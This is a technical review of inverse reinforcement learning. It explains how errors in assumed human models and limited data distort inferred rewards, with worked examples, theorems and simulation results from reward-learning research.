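# Reward error from wrong human models and from limited data: what the experiments show

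## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and how the estimate goes wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a function that scores outcomes or actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse problem, which Ng and Russell formalised in 2000, the learner sees the behaviour and has to find the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that it is very hard to write a reward for grasping an object safely, or for staying polite, that leaves no unintended route to a high score. Learning a reward from people who already do the task well may be easier.

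How much an error in the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between copying a person's behaviour and learning the person's preferences. A wrong reward is acceptable for copying behaviour if the copy is still good, but not for learning preferences.

### From choices to rewards

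The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world that moves in steps. At each step the world is in some state and the person takes an action. The next state depends only on that state and action, and perhaps on chance. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car, where the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the car's physics determines what follows. The reward assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later numbers count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

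The data are usually demonstrations or pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, a person (the demonstrator) does the task while the learner records states and actions. In a pairwise comparison, a person (the labeller) looks at two options and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed labellers pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Labellers took three to five seconds on average to compare each pair, and each task needed between several hundred and several thousand comparisons. Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but could hardly perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

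Neither form of data contains a reward. To get from one to the other the learner needs a human model, an assumed rule that links a person's reward to the behaviour on record. The commonest is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. Choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and become closer to optimal as β grows.

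Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, with the reward of the whole trajectory in place of Q. They also gave a reason for the exponential form. The Boltzmann model follows if a person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible.

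With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds of choosing A equal the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts who will win. They adjusted the model by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the model as a way to make the likelihood of a set of comparisons easy to compute, which doesn't require believing that human values really are logistic.

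Suppose the learner considers only two rewards, each with a starting probability of 50%. A is worth 1 more than B under the first reward and 1 less under the second. The Bradley–Terry model gives a choice of A a probability of 0.73 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second. If the labeller picks A, Bayes' rule weights each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which raises the probability of the first reward to 73%. After three independent choices of A, it would be 95%.

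If the learner instead assumes β = 3, a single choice of A is enough for 95% confidence. The labeller's behaviour is the same, so the extra confidence comes only from the human model.

The full Bayesian update is often intractable when there are many possible rewards, so many methods look only for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. If a labeller prefers A to B 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1.

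### Three sources of error, and a fourth

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A learner has to infer from this behaviour what the student wants.

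We can infer very little about the student from one paper, because they may have had flu that month. Fifty papers would average out the effect of the flu. Sampling error is the part of the reward error that comes from having few observations, and it shrinks as more arrive. In the comparison example, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 with 100 choices and about 0.02 with 10,000.

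Observing fifty papers instead of one would not correct for the student's planning fallacy. If the human model assumes that the student knows how long papers take, it treats each late paper as a decision to be late, and the learner assigns a steadily higher probability to the student not minding. This is misspecification, a difference between the assumed human model and the way the person really behaves. Shah and colleagues explain that adding random noise to the model does not fix the problem, because noise has no direction. The learner still can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

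If publications always lead to a job, the learner may be unable to tell whether the student values the publications themselves or the job, even with the right model of the student's bad planning and an unlimited number of papers to learn from. This problem is called partial identifiability. Several rewards predict the same behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour cannot distinguish between them. Of the three errors, more observations of the same kind fix only sampling error.

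The separation holds up in formal work too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, studied a learner that fits a Bradley–Terry reward while it can only estimate the hidden state of the world. Their bound on the reward error has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how wrong the learner's model of the world is. (A third comes from a mathematical device that keeps the estimate stable.)

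Misspecification can also make a learner's estimates worse as it gets more data. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumed she acted optimally apart from random noise was very confident after six days that she did not care about the paper. When she did the work on day nine, the learner attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (giving immediate costs and pleasures outsized weight), never became confident that Alice did not care.

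The essay lists three things about a person that a learner can easily misread:

- The person's actions. If the learner believes that someone could have done a thing that was in fact impossible for them, it may infer that they were keen to avoid it.
- The person's information. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge will conclude that they wanted a walk.
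- The person's long-term plans. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A learner that decides they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

The last of the three cases is the most worrying because the model predicts well, which is the usual test of a model.

Partial identifiability is a second reason to distrust a good fit, since different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if the learner assumes the person is optimal, a reward that scores every action the same is consistent with anything the person does, because it makes all behaviour optimal. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In sequential tasks, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)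 to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. These terms cancel over successive steps, so the ranking of policies does not change.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that under maximum-entropy choice, a close relative of the Boltzmann model, one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but merely restates it.

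Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard human models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In a new environment there is no such guarantee. For example, the two explanations for the student's papers predict different choices if the student is offered a job that requires no publications. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reports that the common response is to add assumptions, such as that doing nothing has a reward of zero, until only one reward is left. That reward is correct only if the added assumptions are correct.

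The learner cannot escape misspecification by inferring the human model from the same data unless the possible models are restricted in some way. Shah and colleagues recount Armstrong and Mindermann's result that if the rule mapping reward to behaviour can be any function, even infinite data cannot determine the reward, because a planning bias can explain any behaviour that a preference can.

A fourth problem is that the set of rewards the learner considers may not include the correct one. Suppose the learner can score the student's months only by hours worked and papers finished, but the student is driven by fear of the supervisor. Then no reward in the set is correct, however good the human model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* similarly distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the person does not decide in the way the model assumes,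 from statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions are too limited to represent the quantities it is estimating.

### Measuring the error

Measuring the error in an inferred reward requires knowing the true reward, which researchers usually can't know for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter would have to infer a subject's true reward too, using the same doubtful assumptions about how people behave, so their study used simulated people instead. Even when researchers know the true reward, they disagree about what to measure.

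Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured error as ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the inferred and true values of the reward's parameters θ, such as the weights on different features of an outcome. They chose this measure because they did not want to assume anything about where the learner would use the reward, and some environments magnify even a tiny disagreement. However, it counts every numerical difference, including those with no effect on behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to raw numerical distance between rewards for this reason. Multiplying a reward by a large constant puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. The distance can also be almost zero when the rankings are opposite, as happens when a very small reward has its sign flipped.

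Chan and colleagues used log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. It penalises misplaced confidence. Their smallest environments had 64 candidate rewards. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over all 64 has a log loss of 4.2, while one that has lowered the true reward's probability to one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, so inference can score worse than no inference. Log loss does not measure how close the favoured wrong answers are to the true reward.

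Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, so it counts only mistakes that change what the learner does. In the simulations in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), the median regret was 0 for every kind of misspecification tested, even where the learner's beliefs had shifted. The paper compares the learner with one that has the correct human model and the same data, rather than with perfect behaviour as is usual, so regret can be negative when a wrong model happens to help.

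Low regret in one setting is only weak evidence of low regret in another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers A to B to C and a learner that has inferred the order A, C, B. The learner correctly chooses A, but if A becomes unavailable it chooses C, the user's least preferred option. Their alternative to measuring regret, EPIC, compares the two rewards directly. It removes potential shaping from each reward, then computes the correlation ρ between what remains, which is unaffected by differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

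A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret for optimal policies, even in environments with different dynamics, if the comparison covers the situations those policies reach. Regret can still be low when the distance is large. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a practical weakness in EPIC's first step, which evaluates a learned reward in situations far from its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

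STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that depend on a particular environment. Each also removes differences between rewards that cannot matter in that environment, and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Depending on the environment lets these distances bound the worst-case regret from below as well as from above. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

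A toy example shows how far the measures can diverge. It has a single choice between A, B and C, with no later steps. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and EPIC weights the three options equally.

| Measure | Inferred rewards 20, 10, 0 | Inferred rewards 2, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 405 | 2 |
| Regret, all options available | 0 | 0 |
| Regret, A unavailable | 0 | 1 |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.5 |

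The first estimate is about two hundred times worse than the second by squared distance, but by EPIC the first is perfect and the second is faulty. The squared distance reported in a theorem or an experiment therefore does not by itself establish whether the learner would act well or badly. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues on this point.

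## What theory predicts as data grows

As a learner collects more choices from the same person, its estimate of the reward converges. If the human model is correct and only one reward fits the choices, the estimate converges to the true reward. If the human model is wrong, the estimate usually converges to a different reward, which statisticians would call the pseudo-true reward. The bias is the gap between the pseudo-true reward and the true one.

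### Where a wrong model ends up

With unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood learner picks the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the person's actual ones. "Closest" here means the smallest KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, q(a) is the probability the model predicts, and the sum runs over the options. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every option and positive otherwise. All of this also applies outside reward learning. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) describes it as the general behaviour of maximum likelihood when the truth lies outside the set of models considered, given some regularity conditions.

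Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that a Bradley–Terry learner minimises a constant plus an average of KL divergences, one for each pair of options, weighted by how often the data include that pair. If some set of rewards reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities, the learner recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, it picks the rewards that make the weighted average smallest, so the result depends on which pairs the researchers chose to ask about.

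The effect can be large. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, with log odds of 1 each time. No set of rewards can reproduce a circle. If the researchers ask about all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are equal. If they never ask about C and A, the fit puts A at the top, 2 above C. If they never ask about A and B, it puts A at the bottom, 2 below B. The labeller is the same each time and the data are unlimited. (*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar dependence for labellers with limited attention.)

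*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups. When labellers compare answers across the groups, they favour one group overall, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average score.

The same is true of demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that a learner with the wrong decision model still arrives at a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the person's.

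### Bias and variance in a small example

A labeller compares two answers, A and B. B is slightly better, so the true reward gap r(A) − r(B) is −0.2. The labeller also tends to favour whichever answer comes first. A always comes first, which adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing it. The log odds of choosing A are therefore −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the labeller picks A 57% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry learner that doesn't model the habit treats the log odds as the reward gap. With enough labels, its estimate of the gap converges to +0.3, so it ranks A as better.

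The error of any single estimate has two parts: the distance from the estimate to the pseudo-true gap, and the distance from there to the true gap. Squaring the sum and averaging over many possible datasets gives

expected squared error ≈ (pseudo-true gap − true gap)² + 1 / (n·p·(1 − p))

where n is the number of labels and p is the probability of choosing A. The cross term drops out because, in large samples, the estimates scatter evenly around the pseudo-true gap. The squared bias is 0.5² = 0.25 however many labels there are. The variance is 1/(0.574 × 0.426 × n), or about 4.09/n. The two are equal at about 16 labels.

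If the habit adds only 0.05, the learner settles on −0.15. The squared bias is then 0.0025 and the variance barely changes, at about 4.02/n, so the two are equal at about 1,600 labels.

| Labels | Expected squared error, habit of 0.5 | Expected squared error, habit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| 1,600 | 0.253 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.0029 |

Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,600 cuts the error by almost nine-tenths with the weaker habit but barely reduces it with the stronger one.

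When choices are close to even, sampling error falls below the bias at roughly 4 divided by the squared bias labels, so halving the bias quadruples the number of labels required. With a bias of 0.1, this would happen at about 400 labels, within the range that Christiano and colleagues needed for each of their tasks. However, the example has only one unknown number. In a reward model with many parameters, the labels are spread across all of them, so it generally takes more labels for sampling error to fall below the bias.

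The formula is also a large-sample approximation. If all 16 labels agree, which would happen in about one in 7,000 datasets, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite, so in practice the learner needs a cap on its estimates.

Squared error doesn't show whether the bias changes the learner's choice. With the stronger habit, the learner wrongly prefers A about 68% of the time after 10 labels, 93% after 100, and practically always after 1,000, so its regret grows with more data. With the weaker habit, the pseudo-true gap has the correct sign, so regret falls to zero with enough labels even though the estimated gap never becomes exact.

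Randomizing the order of the answers can nearly remove the error caused by the habit, which collecting more labels can't do. If the researchers put A first in a random half of the comparisons and B first in the rest, the habit favors each answer about equally often, and the learned gap converges to −0.19, almost the true gap. This works because the habit depends on an answer's position. Randomizing the order would not correct for a preference for long answers if A is always the longer one.

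In the original design, the learner can't detect the habit from the labels, because an unbiased labeller would produce the same log odds of +0.3 if A were better by 0.3. The learner therefore makes perfect predictions while learning the wrong reward.

Estimating the human model along with the reward doesn't solve this, even if the learner looks for the simplest combination of the two. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), there are always degenerate solutions that explain the behaviour but get the preferences wrong. For instance, someone who always picks B may like B and choose well, or dislike B and choose as badly as possible, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first.

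### Bounding the reward error by the model error

In the labelling example, the error in the reward equals the size of the habit. The relation is less simple in tasks with many steps, because a single reward parameter can affect many actions in many states. Hong and colleagues looked for a general relation between the error in the human model and the error in the reward. They measured the model error by policy divergence, the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. Their two main theorems have opposite implications.

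The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. Take any dataset, any assumed human model and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a possible person who meets all of these conditions:

- The person's policy divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward.
- Every action in the dataset is the person's most likely action in that state.
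- The squared error of the inferred reward is more than half of the largest that the range of rewards allows.

The proof constructs this person by starting with someone who follows the assumed model exactly. It then chooses a reward far from the one the learner will infer. Only if that is their reward does the person have a strong extra preference for the actions in the dataset, confined to a tiny interval around each one. The intervals are so narrow that this preference shifts very little probability, which keeps the divergence small. But the whole dataset lies inside them, so under the correct human model it would be overwhelming evidence for the chosen reward, which the actual learner has ruled out.

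In the paper's illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and they seem to be right, because the person's quirks would have to match a dataset that doesn't exist until the person has acted.

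Unlimited data from this same person would also limit the reward error. The learner picks the reward with the smallest divergence. The divergence at the true reward is already below ε, so the divergence at the inferred reward must be too. The error can then be large only if the model predicts almost the same behaviour for two very different rewards.

The optimistic theorem rules that out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Fix a state and an action, and plot the log of the action's probability against the reward parameters θ. Strong log-concavity requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The larger c is, the faster the model's predictions deteriorate as θ moves away from its best value. Under this assumption,

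E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D(θ*)

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D(θ*) is the policy divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person's policy and the learner's model. With unlimited data the learner's model is enough, and the argument is short:

1. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the person's choices, where π̃ is the assumed model. The learner's estimate θ̃ minimises L.
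2. Every term in the average curves upwards with curvature at least c, so L does too. Moving from the minimum at θ̃ to θ* must therefore raise L by at least (c/2)·‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
3. L(θ) is the entropy of the person's choices, which doesn't depend on θ, plus the divergence D(θ) between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions at θ. The rise in L is therefore D(θ*) − D(θ̃).
4. A divergence is never negative, so the rise is at most D(θ*). Combining this with step 2 gives the bound.

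The published proof, which works with a finite dataset, has a doubtful step. It treats one average as a KL divergence at θ̃ and drops it because KL divergences can't be negative. But the choices in that average come from a person whose reward is θ*, so the average may not be a KL divergence. The argument above avoids this problem.

In the labelling example, the bound is tight only if the learner considers a narrow range of reward gaps. The divergence is 0.031. If the learner considers gaps between −1 and 1, c is 0.197 and the bound is 0.32, not far above the actual squared error of 0.25. If it considers gaps between −5 and 5, c drops to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 9.3, even though the labeller is the same. This happens because the flattest part of the Bradley–Terry curve within the range determines c, and the curve is nearly flat where one option almost always wins.

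The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear limits the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards. Halving the bound on the distance itself therefore requires cutting the policy divergence to a quarter.

They also bounded the divergence itself for two common mistakes. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

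with |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max. A similar bound covers a person who is wrong about how the world responds to their actions. Both go smoothly to zero as the mistake does, but the constants are enormous. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 167. For comparison, someone who always takes one action when the model expects all five equally often has a divergence of only 1.6.

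### What the bound leaves out

The theorem excludes sampling error. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits best (identifiability), and they define the true parameter as the one the correct human model would infer from the same dataset.

In the labelling example, a learner that knew about the habit would subtract 0.5 from the log odds it observed. Its estimate would therefore differ from the ignorant learner's by exactly 0.5, however many labels they had. By this definition the squared error is always 0.25, and the 4.09/n term disappears. A researcher can't use the theorem to decide whether to spend money on a better human model or on more labels.

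Log-concavity can also fail in very simple tasks. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ increases, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid with no randomness and no discounting. From the centre cell, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A learner that sees someone go up can explain it by either a low θ or a high one, and the average of the two is wrong.

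There is reason to expect such cases, because the value of an action is the value of the best plan that begins with it. If different plans are best at low and high values of θ, the action can be attractive at both ends. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases nonetheless satisfied the assumption in their experiments.

### Nearly correct discount factors and dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the human model still leave a learner with the correct optimal policies, or with the correct ranking of all policies. They did not measure numerical distance between parameters.

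The Boltzmann model does best. It yields the correct optimal policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and is most likely to take the best action in every state, however they distribute their mistakes. In the labelling example, the habit of 0.05 meets these conditions, but the habit of 0.5 does not, because the labeller chooses A more often than B.

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model gets the ranking of all policies right only if the person follows that model exactly, except that the learner can have the wrong β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking. With maximum causal entropy, a related model in which the person trades reward against randomness, the learner can similarly be wrong only about the weight on randomness. If the learner assumes the person is perfectly optimal, that assumption has to be exactly right.

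None of the three models guarantees even the correct optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics (the rule for how actions lead to new states). Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct value would lead to similar policies, but two years later they found that this is not guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the earlier yes-or-no criterion with a STARC distance, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and is close to 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. They proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true if the dynamics are wrong.

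An example adapted from the paper shows how this can be true. Ana and Ben can each go straight to the end of a path for a reward of 0, or stop at a halfway point first. Ana gets 1 on reaching the halfway point and nothing afterwards. Ben gets −94 on reaching it and 100 on the following step. Both have a discount factor of 0.95. The detour is worth 1 to Ana and −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1 to Ben, so they behave identically.

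If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, Ana's detour is still worth 1, but Ben's is worth −94 + 0.9 × 100 = −4. Their rewards now rank the two routes in opposite orders. Since the learner can't tell Ana from Ben by what they do, any reward it infers will be wrong for at least one of them.

If the learner assumes 0.949 instead, the same construction works, but Ben's later payment has to exceed 1,000. The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the offsetting rewards have to be. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so a case like Ben's always exists.

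Skalse and Abate's example for dynamics is a grid on which people slip. Someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, and trying to go left earns −1. If the learner assumes that nobody slips, only the straight moves matter, and the two rewards are exact opposites.

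Skalse and Abate also proved in the 2024 paper that a model is robust to small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour exactly when very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour. The Boltzmann model doesn't have this property. Under it, someone with a very weak preference chooses almost at random, so they behave much like someone with a very weak preference for the opposite outcome.

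Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. The theorem applies to sampling error as well as misspecification, because a finite sample also gives the learner a slightly wrong estimate of what the person does.

### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models lead to better rewards, but Skalse and Abate find that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both theorems can be true because they cover different sets of rewards.

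Skalse and Abate use a worst-case criterion. A model fails it if even one pair of rewards is like Ana's and Ben's, though the model may work for nearly every other pair. They acknowledge this, and suggest asking instead whether the error is small with high probability when the true reward is drawn from a known distribution.

Hong and colleagues average over the states a person visits and over possible datasets. More importantly, their assumptions exclude pairs like Ana and Ben. If the learner considered both rewards, two values of θ would predict the same behaviour, which can't happen when the policy is strongly log-concave. Skalse and Abate object that in real problems many rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity holds under typical conditions.

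How much this matters depends on how flexible the inferred reward is. In their simulations, Hong and colleagues estimated a single number, such as the value of reaching a goal, and found that the reward error fell along with the policy divergence. A learner with one number to adjust can't represent Ben's large offsetting payments. Similarly, Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors no longer applies if the true reward is known to be zero for all but one transition. A neural network that assigns a reward to every step isn't restricted in either of these ways.

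The worst case is also more believable for some errors than for others. If the discount factors differed by 0.001, Ben would have to make payments in the thousands that cancel almost exactly, which would be strange behavior for anyone. But paying 94 now for 100 later is an ordinary investment, and a difference of 0.05 between the assumed and actual discount factors is easy to imagine. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

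Neither theory compares misspecification with sampling error. Hong and colleagues exclude sampling error by definition, while Skalse and Abate study the limit of infinite data and assume that large finite datasets behave similarly.

### A bound with both errors in it

The 2026 result by Zolnouri and Cayci includes a term for each. Their learner keeps a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is, which they call a belief, and updates it from noisy observations using a model of the world learned from data. If the world model is wrong, the learner misjudges what happened in the trajectories that people compared. Leaving out logarithms and some constants, the bound on the reward error is

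√d / (ρ·√N) + ε / (ρ·√ζ) + √ζ

with N comparisons, d reward parameters and an average belief error of ε. The quantity ζ sets the strength of the mathematical device that keeps the estimate stable, and ρ plays a similar role to c in Hong and colleagues' theorem.

More comparisons reduce only the first term, which is the sampling term. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, which makes the other two terms proportional to √ε. The sampling term falls to the same size when N is on the order of 1/ε. This matches the labelling example, where the crossing point is inversely proportional to the squared bias.

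The bound is little help in predicting that crossing point in a real project. It's an upper limit, so the actual error may be far smaller. It also divides by ρ, which shrinks exponentially with trajectory length. For ten steps with rewards of at most 1 per step, ρ is about two in a billion.

The analysis also requires the influence of the past on the world's state to fade quickly, so that belief errors don't build up. In one version of the condition, if the observations from any two states overlap by half, the distributions over what comes next must overlap by more than 60% whichever state the world is in. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this can be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds.

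Their model error also differs from a labeller's habit because it lies in the learner's model of the world. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, given what really happened. If the learner can represent the true world, recording more trajectories improves its model of the world, so the model-error term falls even without more labelled comparisons.

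## Simulated demonstrators with known biases

In a simulation, researchers choose the simulated person's bias as well as the reward, so they can give the learner a correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong human model. They can't do this with human subjects. Chan and colleagues note that experimenters can't choose a person's biases, and that people have a mixture of them, including some that psychologists haven't discovered yet.

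The two main sets of simulations seem to conflict. Chan and colleagues found that using a wrong human model can be worse than ignoring the data, while Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model lead to small errors in the inferred reward.

### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman update, a standard way to compute the best plan in a Markov decision process:

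V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′))

V(s), the value of state s, is the total discounted reward the person can expect from there. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. A rational person repeats the update until the values stop changing, then takes the best action in each state.

People can go wrong at any part of this formula. Chan and colleagues changed one part at a time, each with a number that sets the strength of the bias. Here are three of their eight changes:

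- **Illusion of control.** The person replaces P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At n = 3, they treat a 90% chance as 99.9%. Values of n below 1 do the opposite: at n = 0.1, they treat the same chance as 55%.
- **Optimism.** The person replaces P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a)·exp(ω·(r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′))), again rescaled. At ω = 3.16, they treat a 10% chance of an outcome worth 1 more than the alternative as a 72% chance. A negative ω makes them a pessimist.
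- **Prospect bias.** The person replaces a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c·log(1 + |r|), where c sets how much they dislike losses.

Another change replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann choice. In the "extremal" bias, the person cares about the most intense moment of an experience rather than the total. The other three are forms of short-sightedness: a low discount factor, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, and hyperbolic discounting.

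The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two states with random probabilities. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each state's reward could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. For each candidate, Chan and colleagues simulated ten demonstrations from each of the other seven states. The demonstrations were 3, 15 or 30 steps long. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the errors came from approximate inference.

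They scored the learner by log loss, and an even prior over the 64 rewards scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

### When the learner knows the bias

If the human model is correct, the average log loss equals the learner's remaining uncertainty. Data can't increase that uncertainty on average, so the average loss can't exceed 4.16. Chan and colleagues present the results for the random problems as curves, without a table. The losses fell as demonstrations got longer, but further for some kinds of simulated demonstrators than for others.

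Surprisingly, the rational person was not the best teacher. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a rational person, given enough data. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the lowest loss, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann choice with β = 10. (The second of these is really the reverse of an illusion of control, since the person believes that each action's two outcomes are almost equally likely.)

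The reason is that a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In an example from the paper, one action earns θ, a positive whole number, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so the learner finds out nothing about θ by watching them. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. The learner can work out θ from these frequencies, though it needs roughly 70 to 100 choices to tell 2 from 3 at odds of 20 to 1.

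The person's noise turns partial identifiability into sampling error, which more data can fix, so the advantage of biased people over rational ones grew as the demonstration got longer. Prospect bias may be the exception because someone with this bias still plans perfectly, but for a distorted reward.

This doesn't show that biases usually help, because the comparison used the best strength of each bias, chosen after the fact. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Chan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but the design gives 89,600 demonstrations for each type of person at 30 steps, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant.

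The same pattern appeared in a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two rewards. In one layout, a rational person always detours around the hole to reach the larger reward, whatever the smaller one is worth. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward unless it is worth nothing, so their route shows whether it has any value.

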